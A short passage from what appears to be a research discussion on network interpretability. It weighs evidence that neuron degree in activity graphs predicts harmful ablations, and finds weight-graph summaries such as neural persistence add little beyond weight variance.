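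Degree in an activity graph is useful for finding neurons worth ablating, but it is not an established explanation of why their loss is so harmful, because no one has run the matched comparison for hubs. The evidence for summaries of weight graphs is weaker, since keeping the degrees the same did not preserve accuracy and neural persistence added little information beyond the variance of the weights.
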